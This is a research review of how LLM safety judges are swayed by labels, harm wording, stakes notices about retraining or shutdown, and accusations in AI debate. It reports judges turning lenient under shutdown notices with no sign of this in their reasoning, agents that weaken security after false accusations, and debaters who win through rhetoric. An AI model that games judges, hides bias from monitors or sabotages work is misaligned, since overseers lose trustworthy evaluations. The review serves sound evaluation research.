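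Tapwal and colleagues tried to measure how much labels influence a judge's explanations. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, they compared explanations given with and without swapped labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). The average difference was about 0.75 to 0.81. By their formula, 0.5 already means that two texts are unrelated, so such high values are implausible for two explanations of the same choice, and the calculation may not match the formula. They also measured whether an explanation's wording sided with the label. The most affected judge scored only 0.43, where 0.5 would mean no lean either way. Neither result is good evidence that labels change a judge's explanations.

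### Warnings about deceptive evidence

Outside remarks can also improve a model's judgment. In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on news articles. It also fabricated evidence for them, which it revised until it looked credible. Other models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. An "analyst" model then read the claim and its evidence and wrote a warning, which the researchers placed before the evidence.

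The table gives average belief in the hardest claims, where lower scores are better.

| Model | Claim alone | With fabricated evidence | Warning by GPT-4.1 | Warning by GPT-5 | Warning by Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

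Every warning helped. GPT-4.1's undid more than half of the damage in all four models.

These warnings included reasons as well as a label. One fabricated report described X-rays that supposedly revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie to be a woman. Its warning explained that the X-rays made the claim seem scientifically authoritative, but that no credible scholarship supported it. A model can compare such reasons with the evidence and with its existing knowledge.

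By the evidential test, a model is justified in following a warning that carries information it lacks. This is most plausible for GPT-4.1's warnings. GPT-4.1 had written the fabrications, so it may have been better at recognising their weaknesses, and its warnings lowered belief about twice as much as GPT-5's did. But it had only the claim and the evidence, which the other models could also read. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B also benefited from their own warnings. A model's warning to itself contains no outside information, so the benefit here must have come from the extra analysis or from greater suspicion.

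Every claim in the test was false, so suspicion alone could have produced much of the improvement. The analyst's instructions called for a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, so genuine evidence for a true claim would also trigger one. Basta and colleagues' instruction to re-check disputed answers made models reject correct challenges as well as wrong ones, and these warnings might similarly make models reject genuine evidence. Adding true claims with genuine evidence to the test would show whether this happens.

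## Harm wording and stakes in the judge's instructions

A judge's instructions usually contain harm words even when nobody has labeled the response. A developer may ask whether a reply is toxic, define "unsafe", or explain what will happen to a model that scores badly. Unlike a filter's flag, these words give no information about the particular response. A new definition of harm can change which verdict is right, and the judge should then follow it, but its verdict should not change when the developer only rewords the question.

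### Asking whether a text is toxic or non-toxic

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite questions about the same text, such as whether it was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. The tests used 1,000 texts each for toxicity, truthfulness and grammar, and 300 responses to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get a model to help with something prohibited.

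Every judge gave contradictory verdicts on some pairs. The average contradiction rate over the four tasks ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is worse than guessing. Noise explains little of GPT-5-mini's rate, since its verdicts disagreed only 0.8% of the time when the researchers repeated identical prompts.

A contradictory judge has said either yes twice or no twice. If $I$ is the share of contradictory pairs and $L$ is the share of yes answers minus one half, then

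$$\text{yes to both} = \frac{I}{2} + L, \qquad \text{no to both} = \frac{I}{2} - L$$

Applied to the published figures, this gives the last two columns below. All numbers are percentages of pairs.

| Judge | Contradictions on jailbreaks | Contradictions on toxicity | Yes to both, all tasks | No to both, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
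| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.5 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.0 | 44.9 | 11.2 | 47.6 |

All four OpenAI models leaned towards no and all four Llama models towards yes, though mostly by only a point or two. The six Qwen models split evenly.

One of GPT-5's contradictions concerned a response to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. Asked whether the response provided "actionable, concrete guidance", GPT-5 answered yes, because it specified a first-person format, realistic missions and weapons. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, because the response was only a high-level description without steps. A filter would therefore block the response or let it through depending on which question it used. Neither reason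 is absurd, since the instructions don't say how detailed an outline must be to count as concrete.

A judge that leans towards answering no will find less harm when asked whether a text is harmful than when asked whether it is harmless, and a judge that leans towards yes will find more. The word "toxic" or "harmful" in a question therefore doesn't make every judge harsher. A developer could ask both questions and have a person review any contradictory answers, but would have to pay for twice as many verdicts. With GPT-5, the person would review 32 of the 300 jailbreak responses.

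### Rewording one definition of harm

The rest of a judge's prompt can affect its ratings more than the question it is asked. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and used each to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Depending on the prompt, Claude rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful.

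Most of this variation came from copyright requests. The share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, at most 5.4 for any other category, and zero for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average varied. The shared definition, "specific, actionable information" that enables the harmful behaviour, also fits a paraphrased book less well than it fits a recipe for a poison. Prompts that cast the judge as a safety expert produced slightly fewer harmful verdicts (11.4% against 12.9%).

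### Telling the judge what its scores will cause

Gupta and colleagues tested a different kind of harm language, a notice about how the judge's scores would affect the model under evaluation. In one version, models with consistently low scores would be retrained, and in another they would be permanently shut down. In a third, models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users. Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave 18,240 verdicts in all, with and without these notices.

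The responses included safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful texts, and borderline texts that another model had written to be subtly harmful. One borderline answer explained which household chemicals release toxic vapour when mixed but left out the safety advice. The notices had their most consistent effect on borderline responses to HarmBench requests, as the table shows.

| Judge | Ruled unsafe without a notice | Change with retraining notice | Change with shutdown notice | Change with deployment notice |
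|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | −6.0 points | −5.3 points | −4.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −7.1 points | −2.3 points | −9.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 points | −5.3 points | −7.3 points |

Averaged over all four kinds of response on HarmBench and WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, the shifts were between −2.2 and −3.5 points.

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and notice showed no change or more leniency, but their detailed results show 56. Unsafe verdicts became less common in 46 combinations, stayed level in 10 and became more common in 16. The reported p-value, below 0.001, treats the 72 results as independent, but each set of three notices shares one baseline. Averaging over the notices leaves 24 results, with unsafe verdicts falling in 17, rising in 5 and staying level in 2. A split that uneven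 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the leniency is probably real. Across the 72 combinations, it is much clearer on HarmBench (30 down, 3 up) than on WildGuard (16 down, 13 up).

### Whether conflict avoidance explains the leniency

Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback has made judges avoid conflict, so that any mention of high stakes makes them more lenient. The deployment notice is their best evidence. A judge that weighed the consequences of its errors could reasonably be more lenient under the shutdown notice, because a wrong "unsafe" verdict would help to destroy a good model. But it should become stricter under the deployment notice, because a wrong "safe" verdict would expose millions of people to a bad model. The judges mostly became more lenient under that notice too, which is hard to explain if they were weighing consequences.

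Other results fit the explanation less well. If judges wanted to spare the other model, permanent shutdown should have moved them more than retraining did, but the average shifts were −2.6 and −3.0 points. Conflict avoidance also doesn't explain the weak effect on WildGuard. On refusals to answer ordinary MT-Bench questions, which the 72 combinations leave out, every judge became stricter under every notice. DeepSeek-V3 ruled 55% of these refusals unsafe without a notice and 66% with the shutdown notice. (The judges had no definition of "unsafe", and may have been marking the refusals down for being unhelpful.)

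The experiment also lacked a neutral notice, so any official-sounding text might have had the same effect. In the nearest comparison, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added irrelevant version numbers, review notes and similar details to a safety policy. This changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts on records of AI agents' actions, mostly from safe to unsafe. That shift is in the opposite direction to the one Gupta and colleagues found, which is some evidence that the stakes mattered in their experiment. But the judges and the material were different, and only a neutral notice in the original set-up would settle the question. Gupta and colleagues also don't report how much verdicts vary when the same test is repeated, although DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature that makes its verdicts vary.

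DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users", and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that people who monitor a judge's reasoning would miss the bias. That may be right, and it agrees with *The Silent Judge*, where judges also didn't mention the cues. However, the search list also included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Surprisingly, these never appeared in thousands of passages about crimes and dangerous chemicals, so someone should check that the search worked. A keyword search can also miss a paraphrase such as "this model might be removed".

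### Judges that keep their own idea of harm

Instructions can also have too little effect on judges. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and three purpose-built filters, on users' requests under changing definitions of "unsafe". One new definition made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of one of five sensitive subjects unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" counted as unsafe.

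On a set of 779 requests in four languages, following the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the original definition moved their accuracy by at most about 2 points. The judges seem to have relied mainly on an idea of harm learned in training, which happened to match the original definition.

The researchers also gave the judges explanations of unfamiliar terms. In one request, a user wanted to pay a neighbour's child for something called "LeBron", which is slang for masturbation. The request looks innocent without that explanation. On 194 English requests built around recent slang and events, explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests, probably because the judges could already interpret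 most of the terms. Irrelevant explanations had little effect on accuracy in either set.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to be part of why judges keep applying their own standard. When the researchers called the categories 1 and 2 and didn't mention safety, the new definitions changed more than twice as many verdicts. On the multilingual requests, balanced accuracy under the definition that swapped self-harm and sexual content rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe items equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. The neutral prompt also stated the rule for each subject more explicitly, which may explain some of the gain.

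A judge that changes more verdicts can be less accurate. When judges rated replies to the multilingual requests under the stricter definition, the neutral categories lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing.

Most judges could follow an unusual rule when it didn't conflict with what they had learned. When the instructions defined only ball sports as unsafe, most classified texts about sport with over 95% accuracy. But under the same rule, the Claude models and a small Cohere model wrongly labeled as unsafe 15% to 45% of requests that were unsafe only in the ordinary sense.

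### Do these results conflict?

Judges largely ignore a new definition of harm, but it affects their verdicts about as much as a notice about retraining does. The notices shifted the share of unsafe verdicts by about 3 points on average, and the new definitions changed about 5% of verdicts. A notice about retraining gave the judge no new information about the text, and so no reason to change its verdicts, whereas the definitions called for changes to more than 15% of them. A judge can therefore overreact to one kind of instruction and underreact to another. A fixed idea of harm also doesn't necessarily protect a judge from the influence of the low prior scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested.

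The two kinds of instruction probably also affect different items. A notice can change the verdict on a borderline item, but the new definitions required judges to reverse some verdicts that would normally be obvious, for example by condemning neutral information about sex.

Weng and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with rigid judges. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The lenient policy kept the same definition of harm and changed only how much of it to tolerate ("any violation" became "clear and significant violations"), whereas Alloula and colleagues' first new definition changed which subjects counted as harmful. Judges may relax a familiar standard much more readily than they adopt an unfamiliar one. But Alloula and colleagues' stricter definition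 kept the same subjects, so the direction of the change may matter too.

Weng and colleagues drew their cases from a pool in which half were ambiguous, meaning that human labels differed between a strict and a lenient reading. If the 200 cases in this test had the same split, a perfect judge would have changed about half of its verdicts. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many (70.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few (32%), so it would be misleading to describe judges in general as rigid or pliable. Nobody seems to have tested the same judges on the same items with a stakes notice, a neutral notice and a new definition, which would show whether the same models fail in both ways.

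### Stricter, or worse at telling harm from harmlessness

If an instruction raises the number of unsafe verdicts, the judge may have become stricter on everything or worse at recognising harm. Signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) traces to the study of human perception, distinguishes these two effects. It assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm, and that the judge rules the text unsafe when the evidence passes a threshold.

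Let $H$ be the share of harmful texts ruled unsafe and $F$ the share of harmless texts ruled unsafe. *Discrimination* is then $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, the measure that Basta and colleagues applied to disputed answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) pairs it with the *criterion*,

$$c = -\frac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

which is lower when the judge is stricter. Suppose a judge rules on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and a developer then tries two new instructions. (The numbers are invented.)

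| Instructions | Harmful texts ruled unsafe | Harmless texts ruled unsafe | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% |
| "Be alert to any danger" | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 81% |
| A long, confusing policy | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 69% |

Both new instructions nearly double the false alarms, so a test that used only harmless texts would not distinguish them. But the alert judge also catches more harm, and its discrimination between harmful and harmless texts has hardly changed. The developer could undo the change by requiring stronger evidence before the judge rules a text unsafe. The same adjustment would not restore the discrimination lost under the confusing policy.

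The same calculation applies to the stakes experiment, with the borderline HarmBench responses as the harmful texts and the safe answers as the harmless ones.

| Judge and notice | $d'$ without notice | $d'$ with notice | $c$ without notice | $c$ with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, retraining | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, deployment | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3, deployment | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

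The retraining notice made Qwen more lenient towards both harmful and harmless responses, but no less able to tell them apart. The deployment notice may have made the two DeepSeek models worse at telling them apart, but with about 150 responses of each kind, drops of this size could be due to chance. The result also assumes that the borderline responses were harmful. If an accurate answer about chemical vapours is acceptable, some of the extra leniency was an improvement.

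Other evidence suggests that instructions mostly move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how often 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused safe and unsafe requests. Making the safety instructions more explicit and adding a rule for doubtful cases lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, so the models refused more of both kinds. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41). These models were answering requests, however, and judges may respond differently.

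Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a similar pattern among ten recent judges checking 600 answers against a key. With brief instructions, 81% of the judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. With long, detailed instructions, the figure fell to 52%, while accuracy hardly changed. The increase in strictness was small, since the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average and so made only about 21 errors each. The 29-point drop amounts to roughly six verdicts in 600.

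## Accusations made by an opposing debater

The developer who writes a judge's instructions usually wants a correct verdict. A debater wants to win, and may call the other side's answer dangerous for that reason alone. The worry about such accusations can take the form of an argument:

1. Safety training makes model judges give talk of harm more weight than it deserves.
2. A debater can produce such talk whether or not it is true.
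3. The rival's reply does not cancel it.
4. So accusations win verdicts that the accuser did not deserve.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model judge rules differently when one debater calls the other's answer harmful, unethical or offensive. The argument that it does rests on premises about which there is only indirect evidence, from moral dilemmas, criminal cases, quizzes and detective stories.

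Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, come closest to the relevant set-up. In their system, a critic argues that a model's reply is unsafe, a defender answers, and a judge reads the exchange and scores the risk out of ten. They compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on replies to jailbreak prompts. With Qwen3 14B in these roles, agreement with people was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o judging alone reached 0.76, and an earlier multi-agent method using Qwen3 14B reached 0.55.

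So a judge that hears an accusation in every debate can still agree well with people. But the critic and the defender were arguing about a third model's reply, so neither was defending its own answer. Before the debate, a screening step also removed obvious refusals, the cases where a false accusation would be easiest to spot. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's remaining errors favoured the critic.

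### How much weight judges give an accusation

Earlier experiments on remarks from speakers with nothing to gain had mixed results. Danger framing hardly changed verdicts on harmless refusals, but an unexplained "unsafe" from six invented colleagues changed a great many verdicts.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) includes a test of accusations made by one party to a conflict against the other. The researchers took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. Another model then added a sentence to each post. In one version, the narrator accused the other party of a pattern of bad behaviour ("They've done this kind of thing before").

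The accusation changed 10.6% of verdicts. An irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, changed 8.1%, so the accusation itself accounts for about 2.5 percentage points. The irrelevant sentence is a better baseline than Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor of 8.3%, which is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs were not unanimous. A verdict counts as changed when one run differs from the majority of three, and noise alone would cause that less often than it would cause a split among three runs.

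Even those 2.5 points aren't all bias, because a history of bad behaviour can be a good reason to blame somebody. But more than half of the original verdicts already blamed only the other party, so there were fewer verdicts for the accusation to change. The other party also never got to reply.

The accusation worked best of the three sentences meant to shift blame away from the narrator. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming them rose by 1.9 percentage points. If debates work the same way, attacking the rival's answer could be more effective than defending one's own.

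An accuser's tone might add to the effect. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that anger and disgust made models condemn a claim more strongly, whether or not the claim was valid. But models don't always respond to morally loaded details. GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character in the war-crimes appeal, and Posner and Saran note that students given the same case had ignored it too.

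Extra criticism can also make a panel of models reject too much. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a panel of GPT-OSS-120B agents judged research ideas written by a model. Without a critic, the panel accepted 32% of the ideas that deserved acceptance. With two critics and two analysts, it accepted 20%. The larger panel was right slightly more often about the ideas it accepted (92% against 90%), so some of the extra rejections were justified. The second analyst may also have contributed to the change.

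None of these experiments compares a safety-trained judge with an otherwise identical judge without that training, so even if judges do overreact to accusations, safety training might not be the reason.

### False accusations and true ones

A debater can make false accusations, and the usual instructions encourage them. The prompts in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), adapted from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, instruct each debater to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, including the debater whose opponent is correct. It is harder to say whether false accusations persuade as well as true ones.

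*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* (2024) suggests that an opposing debater's accusations often don't mislead the judge. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. The best debaters wrote several drafts of each speech, and another model picked the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate, even though this selection could have rewarded empty accusations. Model judges were right 76% of the time after such a debate, 54% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer, and 48% with no help. Judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

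Those debates had a safeguard that a dispute about harm may lack. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones. They warn that without such a tool, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

A quotation check can only partly verify an accusation of harm. It can confirm that a response tells the user to heat a sealed jar, but not that doing so is dangerous. Similarly, two debaters can quote a joke correctly and still disagree about whether it is offensive. A debater with a weak case could therefore quote accurately but exaggerate the harm, and a judge following the 2024 instruction would have no reason to object.

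*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that debaters can make false accusations as easily as true ones. If its finding extends to accusations, a debater that believes its rival's answer is harmless should be less convincing when it calls that answer harmful. But the study used subjective questions and could not measure whether judges reached the right verdict. Training that rewards only winning might also teach a debater to argue equally well for things it doesn't believe.

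### What a reply can do

The strongest evidence that a reply can counter an accusation comes from simulated criminal trials. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, observe that court records tend to describe the facts as the prosecution sees them. A small model reasoning step by step from such descriptions convicted 53% of innocent defendants. Jeong and Lee then had the model also play a defence lawyer, who challenged the provisional judgment at each of three stages: whether the act was a crime, whether it was justified, and whether the defendant was responsible for it.

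The table adds discrimination ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$), calculated from the published error rates. A lower $c$ here means a harsher judge.

| | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lawyer | 96.1% | 53.2% | 1.68 | −0.92 |
| Lawyer at each stage | 66.1% | 10.7% | 1.66 | 0.41 |

The lawyer prevented most of the wrongful convictions, but a third of the guilty defendants went free. The model became far more lenient but no better at telling the guilty from the innocent, so a reply can evidently outweigh an accusation without making the judge more accurate. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the decision boundary. The procedure also favoured the defence, since no prosecutor answered the lawyer and one successful objection at any stage ended the case.

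Pleading seems much less effective than legal objections. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented cases, with and without a personal statement from the defendant. The statements asked for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse, or combined these. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts were equally severe with and without the statement. Fifteen of the 20 models were harsher on average when the statement was included. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lighter verdict in 8% of cases and a heavier one in 14%, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a lighter verdict in 15% and a heavier one in 5%.

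The average shifts were small, at most 0.6 on a severity scale from 0 to 15, and some of the individual changes are probably noise. Some jurors in Wu's examples treated remorse as an admission, which may show why a statement can backfire. A debater falsely accused of giving dangerous advice would probably do better to point to the line that makes the advice safe than to express regret for any distress.

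According to *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026), models respond to attacks on their character almost entirely with logical defences, whereas people also attack the accuser's character in return. These logical defences should help a judge who wants reasons.

But some models give in. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines AI agents that accept a false accusation about correct work and then damage it, for instance by deleting files or weakening security. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports that abusive debaters needed fewer rounds to convince their opponents. That experiment had no judge, but if a debater conceded a false charge in front of a judge, the charge would look true.

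Replying to an accusation also uses up space. The 2024 debates allowed 150 words per speech. "This answer could kill someone" takes five words, while a careful rebuttal might take 60. Ignoring the accusation can also count against a debater, at least where judges follow rules like those in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), under which they consider the impact of leaving an argument unaddressed. A debater who makes three quick accusations could leave the rival little room for its own case, even if every accusation is weak.

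Judges still do better when they hear from an opponent than when they don't. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both became much less accurate when a single adviser argued for the wrong verdict. They lost less accuracy with debate, which especially helped Qwen, the weaker model. The third premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. How much an accusation still influences the judge after a reply probably depends on how good the reply is. In the 2024 debates, the most common cause of human judges' mistakes was weak arguments from the side with the right answer.

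### Rhetoric in detective debates

The best recent evidence that rhetoric can win debates comes from an experiment with human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 participants each judged one of 68 debates about a detective story with a known solution. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using jargon, extra length, fallacies, or an early claim meant to influence how judges interpreted everything after it.

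The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly matched debate, that would raise the side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. The rewriting helped both correct and incorrect sides. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but the samples were too small to establish an effect for any one of them.

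The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they rewrote it again. The 8.6-point figure therefore reflects rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model, and ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training would also select debaters for persuasiveness, so the figure may be a fair guide to what a trained debater could achieve.

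The other side's speeches did not change, so no one answered the manipulated text, and the experiment can't show what effect a reply would have had. It also doesn't show that talk of harm has any special effect. Both debaters accused a suspect in every version, and none of the manipulations called an *answer* harmful. The closest was begging the question, one of the seven fallacies, which a bare accusation of harm also commits.

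Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection against it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who already disagreed with a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

### Who makes the accusation

Much of the concern that judges are easily swayed comes from experiments in which a user challenges a model. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether the same challenge is as persuasive when the model acts as a judge. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each answer with a conflicting answer and its reasoning from another model. They presented the conflicting answer either as a follow-up message from the user or beside the original in a new prompt that asked the model to judge between them.

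The models accepted the challenge 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time when it was presented side by side. GPT-4o mini accepted it less often as a follow-up (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%). The table shows how often the models accepted the challenge when their own answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Form of the challenge | Accepted when the original was right | Accepted when the original was wrong |
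|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| User's follow-up, with reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| User's follow-up, formal, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| User's follow-up, "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |

A debate resembles the side-by-side version because the judge reads two speakers, neither of whom is its user. Experiments on user rebuttals therefore probably overstate how much a debater could gain by making accusations. But even in the side-by-side version, the models abandoned a correct answer 31% of the time when it was shown with a well-argued wrong one.

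The last two rows differ mainly in wording. Of all the challenges, a bare answer persuaded the models least when worded formally and most when stated bluntly. The formal prompt also included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis, which may explain part of the gap. If a debater's speech reaches the judge as though the user had written it, a blunt "You should reject this answer" might have some of the same effect. Developers can reduce that risk by clearly marking where each debater's speech begins and ends.

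The label on a speaker can also affect a model's judgment. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used arguments between Wikipedia editors that each ended in a personal attack. Four models, three of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, judged whose behaviour was more problematic. The researchers then replaced the attacker's username with "Me" and changed nothing else.

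The models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time when the attacker was labelled with the username and 58.5% when labelled "Me". With the attack removed from the transcript, these rates fell to 48.2% and 38.3%. The label hardly affected whether the models noticed an attack (75.8% and 75.0%), so it seems to have changed whom they blamed more than what they recognised.

Calling someone other than the attacker "Me" made the models slightly more likely to blame the attacker. It also brought a similar gain in identifying the attacker, but Farzi and colleagues attribute much of that gain to elimination, since a model that avoids choosing "Me" has fewer people left to choose from. The gain was largest when only two people were arguing.

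Neutral names such as "Debater A" and "Debater B" should prevent this problem in a debate transcript. It is harder to avoid in moderation, where the accusation may come from a user who writes "this reply insulted me". That user is both the accuser and the narrator, and the judge may favour their account before considering whether the reply was insulting.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use finished debates about which of two responses is better, with the correct verdicts decided by experts in advance. The experimenter would make two versions of each transcript that differ only in one sentence added to a debater's last speech. The added sentence would either accuse the response the opponent defends of being harmful or be a neutral sentence of the same length.

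Some accusations should be true and others false, and both kinds should appear on both sides of the debate. Whether an accusation is true does not determine which response is better, because the better response may still contain a real but minor hazard. The debates should not be ones that researchers selected because they swayed a model.

Different comparisons would test different parts of the argument.

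| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| False accusation or neutral sentence, with the judge told that every debater must accuse | Whether judges overweight an accusation that carries no information |
| The same, with one model before and after safety training | Whether safety training is responsible |
| True accusations or false ones | Whether judges can tell them apart |
| False accusation with a reply or without one | Whether the reply cancels the effect |

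If the accused debater gets an extra speech to reply, it should also get one in the control condition, after the neutral sentence. Otherwise, the judge may favour it just because it said more.

The first comparison is within reach of a small research group. Suppose the accusation moves 7% of verdicts towards the accuser and 2% away. The share of changed verdicts is then $p = 0.09$ and the net shift is $\delta = 0.05$. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the standard formula gives

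$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 280$$

pairs, where a pair is one debate judged once with the accusation and once with the neutral sentence. The experimenter should expect about 25 changed verdicts, roughly 20 towards the accuser and 5 or 6 away. An exact version of the test would need somewhat more pairs.

Noise increases the number of pairs needed. If random variation moved another 3% of verdicts in each direction, detecting the same net shift of 5 points would take about 470 pairs. Judging each version several times and using the majority verdict would help. So would keeping the verdict format fixed, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 23% of verdicts on unaltered dilemmas changed when the model had to give its explanation first, far more than changed with any accusation.

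Detecting a difference between the effects of true and false accusations takes more debates. If false accusations shifted verdicts by 5 points, as above, and true ones by 10 (12% towards the accuser and 2% away), the experimenter would need about 680 debates of each kind. This comparison matters most for debate as a method of supervision. A judge whose verdicts shift by 10 points for true accusations and 5 for false ones is biased, but its verdicts still partly reflect whether the accusations are true. If both kinds shifted verdicts by the same amount, a debater would have no reason to check whether an accusation was true before making it.
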